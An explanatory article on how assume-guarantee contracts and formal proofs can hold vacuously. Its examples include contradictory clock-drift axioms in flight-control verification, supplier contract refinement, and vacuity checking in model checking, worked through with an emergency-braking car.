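# Vacuous and Unrealistically Strong Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Proofs

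## What does an assume-guarantee proof establish, and when does it establish nothing?

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to prove that a system is safe without analysing all its parts at once. For each part, engineers state what it may assume about its surroundings and what it must guarantee in return. They then prove that each part satisfies its own statement, and that the statements together imply a property of the whole system, such as the absence of collisions. The method grew out of the preconditions and postconditions that programmers attach to code. Meyer called the paired statements a "contract", by analogy with a business contract, with the function and its caller as the parties. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) is a monograph that brings together the theory for engineered systems.

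The savings can be large. Backes, Cofer and colleagues (2015) applied the method in *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* to a NASA-designed control system for a simulated transport aircraft, in which four computers check one another. On a laptop, their tool AGREE (the Assume-Guarantee Reasoning Environment) proved the contract of the whole system in 7 seconds and the contract common to the four computers in 115 seconds. The method also saves work when a part changes. Engineers who retrain a neural network, for example, have to recheck only that part, an advantage that Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) stress in *ScenicProver* for systems with learned components.

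Every assume-guarantee proof establishes that if the assumptions hold, the guarantee holds. If the assumptions contradict one another, or don't hold when the car is driven on a wet evening, the proof is still correct but doesn't show that the car meets the guarantee.

### Contracts, environments and implementations

*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) builds the theory from one basic concept, the behaviour, which is a record of the value of every variable in the system over time. For a car, one behaviour might list the speed, the distance to an obstacle and the brake command at each moment of one drive. A component is the set of behaviours it can show.

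A contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours. The assumption A contains the behaviours in which the component's surroundings act as its designer expects, and the guarantee G contains those in which the component does its job. The environment of a component is everything outside it that supplies its inputs, including the other components. An environment is acceptable under the contract if all its behaviours lie in A. An implementation is a component M that meets the contract, and the condition for that is short: the behaviours of M that lie in A also lie in G. In symbols,

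M ∩ A ⊆ G.

Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026) use this condition almost word for word in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026) write it as the implication A ⇒ G in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*. The two versions agree on any single behaviour, so the truth table of implication applies to both.

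| Behaviour lies in A? | Behaviour lies in G? | A ⇒ G | What it means for a braking car |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | surroundings as assumed, car stops in time |
| yes | no | false | surroundings as assumed, car collides |
| no | yes | true | surroundings not as assumed, car stops anyway |
| no | no | true | surroundings not as assumed, car collides |

A collision counts against the component only if the surroundings met the assumption. This leniency is reasonable because the maker of a laser rangefinder specified for clear air should not be responsible for its readings in a snowstorm, and few suppliers could guarantee anything if they had to cover every possible condition.

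When A contains no behaviours, M ∩ A is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so M satisfies the contract whatever M does and whatever G requires. A controller that brakes and one that accelerates would both pass, even if G required a collision. Checking software typically gives no warning of this on its own, because it searches for a counterexample, meaning a behaviour of M that is inside A and outside G. If A is empty, the tool finds no counterexample and reports a proof.

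Even when A is satisfiable, the component may have no behaviour in A. M ∩ A is then empty again, and the component passes. Yu, Incer and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023) call such a component a vacuous implementation in *Contract Replaceability for Ensuring Independent Design using Assume-Guarantee Contracts*. Likewise, if the assumption fails during a single drive, the contract counts as satisfied on that drive even if there is a collision.

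### A car, a stopped obstacle and three components

Suppose a car is moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) toward a stopped obstacle and can brake at 6 m/s². Its controller starts full braking once the perceived distance p is 40 m or less, and keeps braking until the car stops. The perception component is a neural network that estimates distance from camera images, and its guarantee is that p differs from the true distance d by at most b metres. For simplicity, the brakes act at once and perception reports p continuously.

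Stopping from 20 m/s takes 33.3 m of the 40 m, which leaves a 6.7 m margin for error, so b must be less than 6.7 m. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) studies the same arrangement with a perception system that reports at intervals, and also requires at least one new estimate to arrive while the car crosses the margin. At 20 m/s the car crosses 6.7 m in a third of a second, so the system would need to report at least three estimates a second.

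Perception reports p, the planner sets the speed, and the controller decides when to brake. These are their contracts, with the claim about the whole system in the last row.

| Part | Assumption A | Guarantee G |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | the air is clear and the obstacle is in view | p is within b metres of d at every moment |
| Planner | the car starts at 20 m/s | the speed never exceeds 20 m/s |
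| Controller | p is within b metres of d; the speed never exceeds 20 m/s; the brakes deliver 6 m/s²; the obstacle stands still, 100 m away at the start | the car stops before d reaches 0 |
| Whole system | the air is clear and the obstacle is in view; the car starts at 20 m/s; the brakes deliver 6 m/s²; the obstacle stands still, 100 m away at the start | no collision: d stays above 0 |

The 40 m rule is not in the table because it is the implementation. The contract specifies only what the rule has to achieve, so a supplier could use a different rule as long as the car still stops in time.

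### Which guarantee discharges which assumption

Discharging an assumption means showing that it holds, either from another component's guarantee or from evidence about the world. In the example, perception's guarantee discharges the controller's assumption about p, and the planner's guarantee discharges the controller's assumption about speed. The controller's assumptions about the brakes and the obstacle follow directly from the assumption of the whole system, as do the assumptions of perception and the planner. Once all of these are discharged, the controller's guarantee applies, so the car stops before d reaches 0 and does not collide.

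Tools do this bookkeeping automatically. *Creating Better System Models* (Kahn, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small numerical example. The system receives an input below 10, which satisfies its first component's assumption of an input below 20. That component guarantees an output below twice its input, so below 20, which is what the next component assumes.

Some assumptions are not guaranteed by any component. In an emergency-braking model by Narter and colleagues, a safety supervisor sends speed commands to a vehicle. The vehicle assumes that the supervisor will command motion infinitely often, and the supervisor guarantees this. But the supervisor assumes that traffic keeps returning to a state with neither a warning nor an emergency. No component in the model can guarantee this, because it concerns the traffic.

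Assume-guarantee reasoning can also go wrong when components form a loop. Backes and colleagues describe two components that feed each other, each assuming a positive input and guaranteeing a positive output. Each guarantee seems to discharge the other component's assumption. But if both output −1, both receive a negative input, so both assumptions fail and both contracts hold even though neither output is positive. AGREE avoids this problem by putting the components in a fixed order. To discharge a component's assumption at the current time step, it uses current guarantees only from components earlier in the order. From the rest, it uses only guarantees up to the previous step.

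Kanno and colleagues, whose contracts do not use time steps in this way, proved exactly when local contracts together guarantee the global specification. Each agent's specification must imply what its neighbours assume about it, and there must be no loop in which each agent can violate the next one's assumption. The braking example meets both conditions. The controller relies on perception and perception relies on the weather, with no dependence in the opposite direction.

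Discharging stops at the lowest level, where someone has to show that the real components implement their contracts. AGREE assumes that the lowest-level contracts are true, as *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) explains, so this has to be shown outside the tool. For a braking rule, a proof about the code can show it. Perception is harder because machine-learning modules come without specifications, as *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) points out. Engineers have to construct a contract for the module from data and then test on data whether the module satisfies it.

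Vin and colleagues combine several kinds of evidence for an emergency-braking system much like the one above. A perception system reports distance within an error bound, a control system brakes fully below a danger threshold, and an actuator slows the car. They proved the control system's braking behavior in the proof assistant Lean 4. For the actuator, they assumed that full braking produces the required slowdown with a probability of at least 99%. They took the error bounds of the radar and the laser from the manufacturers, whose guarantees cover only a lead car of sufficient width and air free of rain and snow. They ran simulations for the remaining conditions. The resulting probability that the car keeps its distance is only as reliable as those figures and the simulator.

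### Four ways the proof can be empty

Suppose a tool has accepted a proof that the car does not collide. The proof can still be worthless.

The assumptions may contradict one another. One engineer writes into the controller's contract that perception is never off by more than 2 m. Another, who has seen the sensor read short, adds that p is always at least 3 m below d. No behaviour meets both conditions, so A is empty and any controller satisfies the contract.

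A contract may also be impossible to implement. Suppose the controller must brake fully whenever p is 40 m or less, and must never brake harder than 3 m/s² while another car follows close behind. It can easily meet both demands on an empty road, but with a car close behind and p at 35 m, no brake command satisfies both. A system proof that relies on this controller is therefore about a machine that cannot exist. A contract is realizable if someone can build a component that always has a permitted response to every input A allows, so this contract is unrealizable. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) reports encountering this problem in practice, in proofs that succeeded because the component contracts were wrong.

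A component can also make its own assumption false. Suppose perception's guarantee covers only a level camera, and the system contract assumes that the camera is level. Full braking pitches the car's nose and the camera down, and perception's error grows past b. The controller's contract then no longer constrains it, so it could release the brakes and run into the obstacle while every contract in the table still held. Assuming a level camera is reasonable for a car at constant speed, but not for one that has to brake, which is the controller's job.

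In the remaining case, which requires no mistake in the contracts, the assumption is possible but does not hold in operation. The proof takes b = 5 m and its arithmetic is correct, but on a rainy evening the network keeps reporting the obstacle 9 m farther away than it is. Braking starts at a true distance of 31 m instead of 40 m. The car needs 33.3 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s. The contracts assumed clear air, which the rain violated. If the same error had occurred in clear air, the network would not have been an implementation of perception's contract. In both situations the controller's assumption is false and the car hits the obstacle.

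### Defects of logic and a question of fact

Contradictory assumptions, contracts that nobody can implement and components that make their own assumptions false are logical defects in the contracts and the system model, so a tool can find them before anyone builds a car. But further proof cannot establish whether a particular network stays within 5 m of the true value in the rain; somebody has to measure it.

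*Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2013) makes this distinction for safety cases, the structured arguments developers give to justify that a system is safe enough to use. Formal methods can in principle resolve doubt about the reasoning. Reducing doubt about whether our knowledge of the system and its environment is complete and accurate requires human experience and insight, and Rushby considers this the main challenge.

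This distinction is less clear in practice. A tool can discover that braking tilts the camera only if the model includes the suspension. Otherwise, engineers won't find the defect until a test drive. The realizability algorithm of Gacek and colleagues can also run forever on some contracts over the integers.

According to a formula in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), a real system satisfies a guarantee if the model satisfies it and the assumption holds for the pairing of that model with the real system and its surroundings. A proof about the model establishes the first condition but not the second. The paper also defines an assumption as a statement that can be true and can be false, which excludes contradictory assumptions.

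Li and colleagues then examined the 423 assumptions in 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published between 2014 and 2024. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, at 27% of the labels they gave to guarantees. Of the labels for assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. The researchers chose the papers themselves, and they note that some perception assumptions are part of larger abstract models, so the 8.5% probably understates how often the subject comes up. Even so, whether the braking car stops in time depends on a bound on perception error, a kind of assumption that this literature often leaves unstated.

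## How can assumptions contradict one another without anyone noticing?

The contradiction between the two statements about the distance sensor in the braking example is easy to spot when they are side by side. Contradictions are much harder to see when the assumptions are pages apart or conflict only for certain values. Some have gone unnoticed through machine-checked proofs, peer review and years of citations. A well-documented case concerns the clocks in flight-control computers.

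### Why flight-control computers need synchronised clocks

A much-quoted requirement for passenger aircraft is that the flight-control system fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. No single computer is that reliable, so designers install several and have them vote on each command to the control surfaces. Voting only works if the computers use the same data at about the same time. *Formal Verification of Algorithms for Critical Systems* (Rushby and von Henke, 1993) describes a test flight of the experimental AFTI-F16, whose three computers ran without synchronisation. Sensor noise and small timing differences caused them to take different branches of the control program, and each computer declared the others failed. The aircraft flew home on one of them, although no hardware had broken.

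Synchronising clocks is difficult because a faulty clock can show different times to different computers. Suppose A's clock reads 2:00 and C's reads 2:01, while B's broken clock shows 1:58 to A and 2:03 to C. A sees C one minute ahead and B two minutes behind, so it sets its own clock back. C sees A one minute behind and B two minutes ahead, so it sets its clock forward, and the two good clocks move further apart. Some algorithms can withstand such faults, but the arguments for them are intricate. Rushby and von Henke used a proof tool called EHDM to check the published proof of one of them, the Interactive Convergence Algorithm, and found that four of the proof's five lemmas were false or otherwise flawed.

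Machine checking finds errors in the steps of a proof, but the tool takes the axioms, the statements from which the proof starts, as given. Rushby and von Henke's axioms had a small gap in their definition of a good clock, which required the clock's rate to be off by less than ρ/2, where ρ is the maximum drift rate. In *Verifying the Interactive Convergence Clock Synchronization Algorithm Using the Boyer-Moore Theorem Prover*, Young (1992) repeated the proof in a different tool and noticed that no clock meets this definition when ρ is 0, because no error is smaller than zero. In Young's words, "if all clocks are perfect no clocks are good". Changing "less than" to "at most" fixed the definition.

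### An axiom that no clock satisfies

A later contradiction was not limited to a special value. In *Systematic Formal Verification for Fault-Tolerant Time-Triggered Algorithms*, Rushby (1999) wanted to save engineers from redoing the timing part of such proofs for every new algorithm. The paper covers time-triggered systems, such as the Boeing 777's data bus, in which each computer acts when its own clock reaches a scheduled time.

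The main theorem compares a time-triggered system with an idealised one in which all computers move in lockstep and messages arrive instantly. If both start in the same state, they are in the same state at the beginning of every round of communication. Engineers can therefore verify an algorithm in the idealised system, which has no clocks, and apply the result to the real one.

The theorem makes four assumptions about working processors: their clocks always move forward, drift only slowly and stay close to one another, and their messages arrive within a maximum delay. Rushby formalised the theorem and its assumptions in the theorem prover PVS and checked the proof in less than a day, reporting that "no errors were discovered".

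The drift assumption uses C(t) for the reading of a clock at real time t. For any two times t1 and t2,

(1−ρ)(t1−t2) ≤ C(t1)−C(t2) ≤ (1+ρ)(t1−t2).

Here ρ is a small positive number, below one in a million even for inexpensive hardware. The idea is that over any stretch of time a clock advances by the right amount, to within a fraction ρ. To keep the numbers readable, let ρ be 0.1. With t2 = 0 and t1 = 10, the clock must advance by 9 to 11, which is sensible.

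But the axiom covers all pairs of times, including t1 = 0 and t2 = 10. Then t1−t2 is −10, and the axiom becomes

−9 ≤ C(0)−C(10) ≤ −11.

No number is both at least −9 and at most −11. Even a perfect clock, whose difference is −10, violates the axiom. The same contradiction arises for any positive ρ, because multiplying by a negative number swaps the two bounds. If t2 is later than t1 by h, the axiom implies −(1−ρ)h ≤ −(1+ρ)h, which simplifies to 2ρh ≤ 0. This is false whenever ρ and h are positive, so no clock satisfies the axiom.

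This proof comes from Pike (2005), *A Note on Inconsistent Axioms in Rushby's Systematic Formal Verification for Fault-Tolerant Time-Triggered Algorithms*. Pike found two more contradictions in the axiom, each exposed by repairing the one before. They arose because the clocks in the formal version count whole ticks upward from zero, while real time is continuous and has no beginning.

| Version of the drift axiom | Why no clock satisfies it | Repair |
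|---|---|---|
| Original | The bounds swap when t2 is later than t1 | Apply the axiom only when t1 ≥ t2 |
| First repair | Over 0.5 ticks of real time (with ρ = 0.1), the clock must advance by between 0.45 and 0.55, and no whole number lies in that range | Round the lower bound down and the upper bound up |
| Second repair | Going back far enough in time, the reading would have to fall below zero | Allow negative readings |

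Two of the other three assumptions also had problems. One required a later time to always give a strictly higher reading. A clock that counts whole ticks can't do this, since there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Pike weakened "higher" to "at least as high", and the assumption then followed from the repaired drift axiom and was no longer needed as a separate axiom.

The other concerned messages. In the formal version, a processor sends a message at time t if and only if the recipient receives it at some time between t and t+δ, where δ is the maximum delay. The "if" direction means that one reception implies a sending at every moment of the preceding interval of length δ. Another constraint forbids two sendings that close together.

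### What the contradiction put at risk

In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement. A prover can derive 0 = 1 from −9 ≤ −11, and can then derive that the lockstep theorem holds however long messages take to arrive.

Rushby did not derive his theorem this way. His printed proof uses the drift axiom once, to bound how far the recipient's clock advances while a message is in transit. That calculation subtracts an earlier reading from a later one, which is the harmless order. The resulting scheduling rule is that the time set aside for communication must exceed the sum of the sending offset, the largest difference between clocks, and (1+ρ)δ. In an extended version of the theory, presented in the talk *Modeling Time-Triggered Protocols and Verifying Their Real-Time Schedules* (Pike, 2007), the corresponding rule rounds its delay term up to a whole tick, so the repair left the engineering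 advice almost unchanged.

Pike agreed that Rushby's proofs did not depend on the contradictions. But Rushby had designed the axioms for other people to build on, and someone with less expertise could have used a contradiction in a proof without knowing it.

Pike was one of the people who built on Rushby's axioms, while working on SPIDER, a NASA communication bus for flight control. Pike (2005) explains in *Formal Verification of Time-Triggered Systems* that SPIDER's protocols depend on one another. Clock synchronisation assumes that the system diagnoses faulty nodes correctly, and diagnosis assumes that the clocks are synchronised. Pike added new axioms to Rushby's and feared that they might have introduced a contradiction. Ruling this out required finding a model, which here means concrete definitions of a clock, and of everything else the axioms mention, that satisfy all the axioms at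 once.

No model worked, although the new axioms looked right. After "longer than I'd like to admit", Pike realised that the fault was in the original axioms. Referees for both the conference and journal versions had missed it, as had the researchers who cited the work, including Pike. A Google Scholar search at the time found 36 citations.

Pike concluded that a formal verification should include a demonstration that some implementation, preferably the obvious one, satisfies the axioms. Rushby and von Henke had made a similar recommendation in 1993. They wrote that a theorem is useless if nothing can satisfy its assumptions, and that a specification language should help its users show that their axioms have a model. Rushby therefore knew about the danger, but he still published contradictory axioms six years later. A lack of tool support may be part of the reason, since the technical report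 on the PVS feature that Pike used to look for a model dates from 2001.

### An assumption that was merely too strong

Another clock proof had a problematic assumption, even though real clocks can satisfy it. Schneider published a general argument in 1987 covering many synchronisation algorithms, and Shankar checked it by machine. Any system that meets Shankar's 11 conditions keeps its working clocks synchronised. In *Verification of Fault-Tolerant Clock Synchronization Systems* (1993), Miner made the first attempt to apply the result to an actual design.

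The difficulty was a condition called bounded delay, which limits how far apart in time any two good clocks can resynchronise. For some algorithms this is the key property that keeps the clocks together, and proving it can be as hard as proving synchronisation. An engineer who assumed it would be assuming much of the conclusion. Miner adjusted the other conditions so that they implied bounded delay, checked the new proof by machine, and dropped the assumption.

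No clock could satisfy Rushby's drift axiom, but some systems do satisfy bounded delay. Shankar's theorem was therefore not vacuous, since anyone who could establish bounded delay could use it, and a test for contradictions would not have flagged the assumption. Miner noticed the problem with bounded delay in much the same way as Pike, by trying to apply general axioms to something concrete.

### Contradictions that arise when suppliers refine contracts

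Rushby's axioms were all in one place, but in contract-based design, different companies often write different parts of the specification, and each may later refine its own part. Refining a contract means replacing it with a stricter one. The new assumption must allow every environment the old one allowed, and in those environments the new guarantee must rule out everything the old one did. A component that meets the refined contract therefore also meets the original, so suppliers can refine their contracts without consulting anyone.

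Yu and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an example in which an integrator needs a system that multiplies its input x by four when x is at least 2. The integrator splits the job between two components that each double their input, with z as the signal between them. The supplier of the first component then refines its contract.

| Contract | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| System | x ≥ 2 | y = 4x |
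| First component | x ≥ 0 | z = 2x |
| Second component | z ≥ 1 | y = 2z |
| First component, refined | x ≥ −5 | z = 2x and x < 1 |

The original contracts work. If x is 3, then z is 6 and y is 12. The refined contract accepts more inputs than the original and has a stricter guarantee, so it passes the refinement check. The two components combined still refine the system contract.

But the system will only ever receive inputs of 2 or more. The refined contract permits a behaviour if z = 2x and x < 1, or if its assumption fails, which means x < −5. For the intended inputs, a behaviour would have to satisfy

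((z = 2x and x < 1) or x < −5) and x ≥ 2,

which is impossible. Whatever the suppliers build to these contracts, it has no behaviour in the intended environment, so it is a vacuous implementation.

The mistake was to put "x < 1" in the guarantee. Because x is an input, the first component cannot stop its surroundings from sending it a 3. The same mistake in the braking example would be for the perception supplier to guarantee that the obstacle is never closer than 50 m. The absence of collisions would follow immediately, but a camera cannot control how close the obstacle is.

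### Receptiveness and its cost

Yu and colleagues show that a chain of suppliers can produce a contradiction even when every step satisfies a condition they call replaceability, which requires the new guarantee to permit at least one behaviour that the old assumption allows. Suppose the original contract asks for y = 2x whenever x ≥ 0. The first supplier widens the assumption to x ≥ −2 but adds x ≤ 4 to the guarantee. The next supplier widens the assumption to x ≥ −4 and adds x ≤ −1. Each supplier can find an overlap with the contract it received, from 0 to 4 in the first step and from −2 to −1 in the second. But no input from the original contract's range, x ≥ 0, survives both steps.

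Their solution is a stronger condition called receptiveness. A contract is receptive if, for every input that its assumption allows, its guarantee permits at least one behaviour. The refined doubling contract is not receptive because its assumption allows x = 3 but its guarantee permits no behaviour for that input. Suppliers can check their own contracts for receptiveness without seeing the system contract or other suppliers' contracts.

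Yu and colleagues proved that if the last contract in a chain of refinements is receptive, every input allowed by the first contract still has a permitted behaviour. The same holds for components in a line, where each takes its inputs only from outside or from earlier components. They also proved that a receptive contract can't refine a non-receptive one. So a supplier who receives a non-receptive contract knows that the mistake was made earlier and that further refinement can't fix it.

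The check is computationally demanding, however, because receptiveness is a claim about every allowed input, whereas a single example can show that a set of assumptions is consistent. An algorithm can always settle such a claim when the contracts use whole numbers with addition, but no algorithm can do so in every case if they also multiply variables. When the paper appeared in 2023, existing contract tools did not check for the problem.

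Receptiveness also fails to protect systems with feedback. In another example by Yu and colleagues, the first component may use either y = b + 1 or y = xb, and the second takes y and computes b = y + 1. With y = xb, the solution is y = x/(1−x), as the system contract requires. But the first component's supplier implements y = b + 1, a valid refinement that is also receptive. Substituting the second equation gives y = y + 2, which has no solution. The researchers left the extra conditions for feedback to future work. This is a serious gap for control systems, since a controller normally works in a loop with the machine it controls.

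### When composition adds an assumption nobody wrote

Combining contracts can also produce a new assumption that is consistent but excludes the situation of interest. In the emergency-braking model of Narter and colleagues, the supervisor may command any speed between d/10 and d/5 m/s when the road is clear, where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres. The vehicle's contract assumes that any command to keep moving is for at least 2 m/s. At 16 m the supervisor may command 1.6 m/s, which violates that assumption.

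Their tool found the conflict and resolved it by adding a condition to the combined contract that the obstacle is at least 20 m away whenever the road counts as clear. Neither component's contract contains this condition. The supervisor's contract treats every distance above 15 m as clear, so the combined assumption rules out distances between 15 m and 20 m.

According to the combined contract, a car at distance d from a stationary obstacle will be at least 4d/5 − 0.5 metres away one second later. From 20 m or more, that is at least 15.5 m, so the road still counts as clear, and the assumption then requires the distance to be at least 20 m. The same reasoning applies to each following second, so under the assumption, the car never gets closer than 20 m to a stationary obstacle. The assumption is not contradictory, because other traffic can satisfy it, for example a vehicle that suddenly cuts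 in at 12 m.

Narter and colleagues chose most of the numbers for illustration, and no real car depends on them. Their tool did print the condition for an engineer to read. A tool that checks only whether the assumptions are consistent would have reported that they are.

### Asking a solver for one behaviour

The most direct test for contradictions is a satisfiability query, in which an engineer gives a solver all the assumptions together and asks for one behaviour that satisfies them. The assumptions are consistent if the solver finds such a behaviour and contradictory if it proves that none exists. For the two statements about the distance sensor, the solver answers immediately.

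The query has to include every contract and assumption, though. In the doubling example, an engineer who checks only the two suppliers' contracts will find no contradiction, because the refined first component and the second component have behaviours in common, such as x = 0.75, z = 1.5 and y = 3. The contradiction appears only when the engineer adds the system's own assumption that x is at least 2.

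A solver that checks a fixed number of steps can also miss a contradiction that only arises over an infinite run. Narter and colleagues give the example of a quantity u that is never negative and falls by at least 1 at every step. If u starts at 50, it can do this for 50 steps, and a higher starting value allows more. The solver will therefore find a satisfying behaviour for any fixed number of steps, even though no behaviour can meet both conditions forever.

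A single behaviour is weak evidence. The dangerous situation may never arise in that run, which is what vacuity checks are designed to detect. The guarantees may also conflict on other inputs, and finding such a conflict requires a realizability check.

### Trying to prove "false"

An engineer can also use a prover to try to derive "false" from the assumptions alone. If it succeeds, the assumptions are contradictory. In program verifiers, this check is called smoke testing. The tool tries to prove "false" at various points in a program, and success at a point the program should be able to reach is a warning sign.

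This test would easily have caught the drift axiom, since substituting t1 = 0 and t2 = 10 is enough to derive "false". But if the prover fails to derive "false", the assumptions may still be contradictory, because the prover may have run out of time or never tried the right substitution.

A prover that works by plugging in particular values can never find certain contradictions. One example is Rushby's assumption that a later time always gives a strictly higher reading, when it is applied to clocks that count whole ticks. Any finite list of times can satisfy this assumption. A thousand times, for instance, can have the readings 1 to 1,000 in order. The contradiction arises only when all real-number times are considered together.

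### Supplying a concrete model

Pike recommends the third test. The engineer, rather than a solver, proposes a definition for everything the axioms mention, and the prover checks that each axiom holds under those definitions. Muñoz demonstrates this in PVS in *Theory Interpretations*, using the weakened version of the assumption about later times. The proposed clock rounds real time down to a whole number. PVS then requires a proof that a later time, rounded down, is never less than an earlier time rounded down, which is easy to give. The proof would fail for the original strict version, because 0.2 and 0.7 both round down to 0.

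A successful model shows that the axioms are consistent, provided the logic of PVS is consistent. The engineer must still check that PVS has generated a proof obligation for every axiom. Muñoz points out that it generates none for an axiom such as 1 = 0, which contains nothing to define. It also generates none if the engineer supplies the clock as an ordinary parameter of the theory. Pike found that a failed attempt is hard to interpret, because the fault may lie in the axioms or in the proposed model.

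The prover that Young used has a mechanism that makes this test compulsory by accepting a group of axioms only if the user supplies a model for them. Young used it for the parameters of the Interactive Convergence Algorithm. The model had one clock, no faulty clocks, no drift and no error in reading other clocks. It satisfied every constraint, so the constraints are consistent, but the model is trivial because a single clock doesn't need to be synchronised.

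Whether the constraints can be met for a real aircraft depends on the numbers. Let n be the number of clocks, m the number of faulty ones, ε the largest error in reading another clock, and δ the largest permitted difference between good clocks. Each computer ignores any clock that differs from its own by more than Δ. Leaving out drift, which only makes things harder, two of the constraints are

Δ ≥ δ + ε and δ ≥ 2ε + 2mΔ/(n−m).

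With four clocks, one faulty, and a reading error of 1 microsecond, both constraints hold if δ is 8 microseconds and Δ is 9. With three clocks, one faulty, the second constraint becomes δ ≥ 2ε + Δ. Combined with the first, this gives δ ≥ δ + 3ε, which is impossible if there is any reading error. So for an aircraft with three computers, like the AFTI-F16, the assumptions needed to tolerate one faulty clock contradict one another, even though the prover has accepted a model of the general constraints. The engineer has to build the model with the actual aircraft's numbers to find the contradiction.

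## How does vacuity checking find properties that pass for the wrong reason?

Young's model with a single clock satisfied every constraint, but it had nothing to synchronise. A property of a system can also pass vacuously. For example, suppose hardware that shares a data bus among several users must satisfy the rule "every request is eventually granted". If the hardware never receives a request, the rule holds even if the granting circuit is missing.

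Engineers often test such rules by model checking. They describe the system as a set of states and the possible steps between them, and a program called a model checker explores every state the system can reach. If the rule can fail, the program prints a run in which it fails. If the rule holds, most model checkers don't give an example of a run that satisfies it, as Kupferman and Vardi point out in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003), so the engineer doesn't learn whether a request ever arrived.

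In the usual notation, the rule is AG(request → AF grant). AG means "at every moment of every run", and AF means "on every run, now or later". The part before the arrow is the antecedent, or trigger. In 1994, Beatty and Bryant described the problem of a trigger that never occurs and named it antecedent failure, according to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010).

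### Replacing part of the property

Beer and colleagues gave a more general definition. A property passes vacuously if it holds in the model and contains a subformula (a part of the formula) that could be replaced by anything without changing the result. In a system without requests, "AF grant" is such a subformula, because the rule that every request is eventually followed by a grant would hold no matter what it required after a request.

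Trying every possible replacement for a subformula would take too long, but one is enough when the subformula occurs only once. The replacement that makes the whole property hardest to satisfy is always either "true" or "false", and if the property still holds with that one, it holds with all the others. Which of the two is hardest depends on the subformula's polarity, meaning whether it sits under an even or an odd number of negations. The left side of an implication counts as negated, because "if a then b" means "not a, or b".

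The procedure has four steps:

1. Check the original property. If it fails, there is an ordinary error to fix first.
2. Pick a subformula. Replace it by "false" if it is under an even number of negations, and by "true" if the number is odd.
3. Check the changed property on the same model.
4. If the changed property passes, the original passed vacuously. If it fails, the model checker prints a counterexample, which serves as a witness for the original property.

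For the bus, replacing "AF grant" with "false" gives AG(request → false), which means that no request ever arrives. If this formula fails, the counterexample is a run that contains a request. The original rule holds on every run, so the hardware grants the request in this one, which gives the engineer a concrete example where the rule applies and is satisfied.

### The check applied to the braking car

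For the car from the earlier example, an engineer might check the property "whenever p is 40 m or less, the car brakes to a halt", written formally as AG(p ≤ 40 → AF halted). Suppose the car in the model always approaches the obstacle at 20 m/s, and p stays within 5 m of the true distance. The property holds in this model.

Suppose the engineer gives the camera a minimum range of 50 m by mistake, so that p never falls below 50. The controller never brakes and the car drives into the obstacle, but the property still holds because its trigger never occurs. The property has two parts that vacuity checking can replace.

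| Replacement | What the changed property means | Correct camera model | Camera model with the 50 m mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AF halted" becomes "false" | p never falls to 40 m | fails, with a witness in which the car brakes and halts | passes, so the original was vacuous |
| "p ≤ 40" becomes "true" | the car halts on every run, whatever p is | passes, so the original was vacuous | fails, because the car never brakes |

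The check works as intended in the first row, where it exposes the camera mistake and gives the correct model a clean result. In the second row, it reports a vacuous pass for the correct model. The report is accurate because every run in this model ends at an obstacle and the car always halts, so the condition on p makes no difference. But neither the controller nor the property needs fixing. At most, the engineer might add some runs with an empty road.

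### How common vacuous passes are

Beer and colleagues wrote in 1997 that "typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously" in the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design. They added that such passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. Gurfinkel and Chechik quote both statements as evidence that vacuity matters in practice.

The 20% figure is a rule of thumb from one laboratory's experience with chips in the 1990s, reported as typical without the number of designs or properties behind it. It also describes first runs, when the model of the environment is newest and has the most mistakes. It is good evidence that engineers should expect vacuous passes early in a project, but it doesn't show what share of the properties in a finished proof are vacuous, and it has no direct bearing on control systems with neural networks.

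### Checking every part

The original IBM check replaced only one subformula per property, as in the first row of the table, and worked only for a restricted set of formulas. Kupferman and Vardi extended it to a much richer logic, CTL*, and to all subformulas of a property.

One test case in Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* was a floating-point multiplier that came as an example with a verification tool. The IBM check found nothing wrong with the multiplier's properties, because their triggers do occur. One property was, roughly, that if a computation starts with two valid numbers, the result is a valid number. For the more thorough check, Purandare and Somenzi replaced each of the smallest parts of this property in turn, and 20 of the 24 changed versions passed.

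They looked into the reasons and found two errors. The model of the environment never set one of the circuit's inputs, and an overflow could corrupt the top bit of the exponent. They also found that the output was valid whatever the inputs were, so they could drop the trigger to get a stronger property. The checks took little computing time because their algorithm checks the original and changed versions in one pass and shares the intermediate results.

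The thorough check also produces some reports that aren't useful. In a model of philosophers who share chopsticks, it found a simpler wording for the rule that two neighbours can't hold the same chopstick. The two wordings were equivalent, so changing the rule would not have improved the verification. Purandare and Somenzi considered such reports acceptable, and said that most of the vacuous passes they found led to better verification.

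Several parts of a property may also be replaceable one at a time but not together. If a car always brakes and sounds a warning near an obstacle, the property "it brakes or it sounds a warning" still holds if either half is removed, but not if both are. *How Vacuous is Vacuous?* presents a method for finding the largest replaceable parts and the combinations of parts that can be replaced together.

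### When the same part occurs twice

The shortcut with "true" and "false" fails when a subformula occurs with different polarities. An example is the property "if the brake is on now, it is on at the next step". Replacing "the brake is on" with "true" in both places gives "if true, then true", and replacing it with "false" gives "if false, then false". Both hold, so the test would report that the brake is irrelevant, even though the property is only about the brake.

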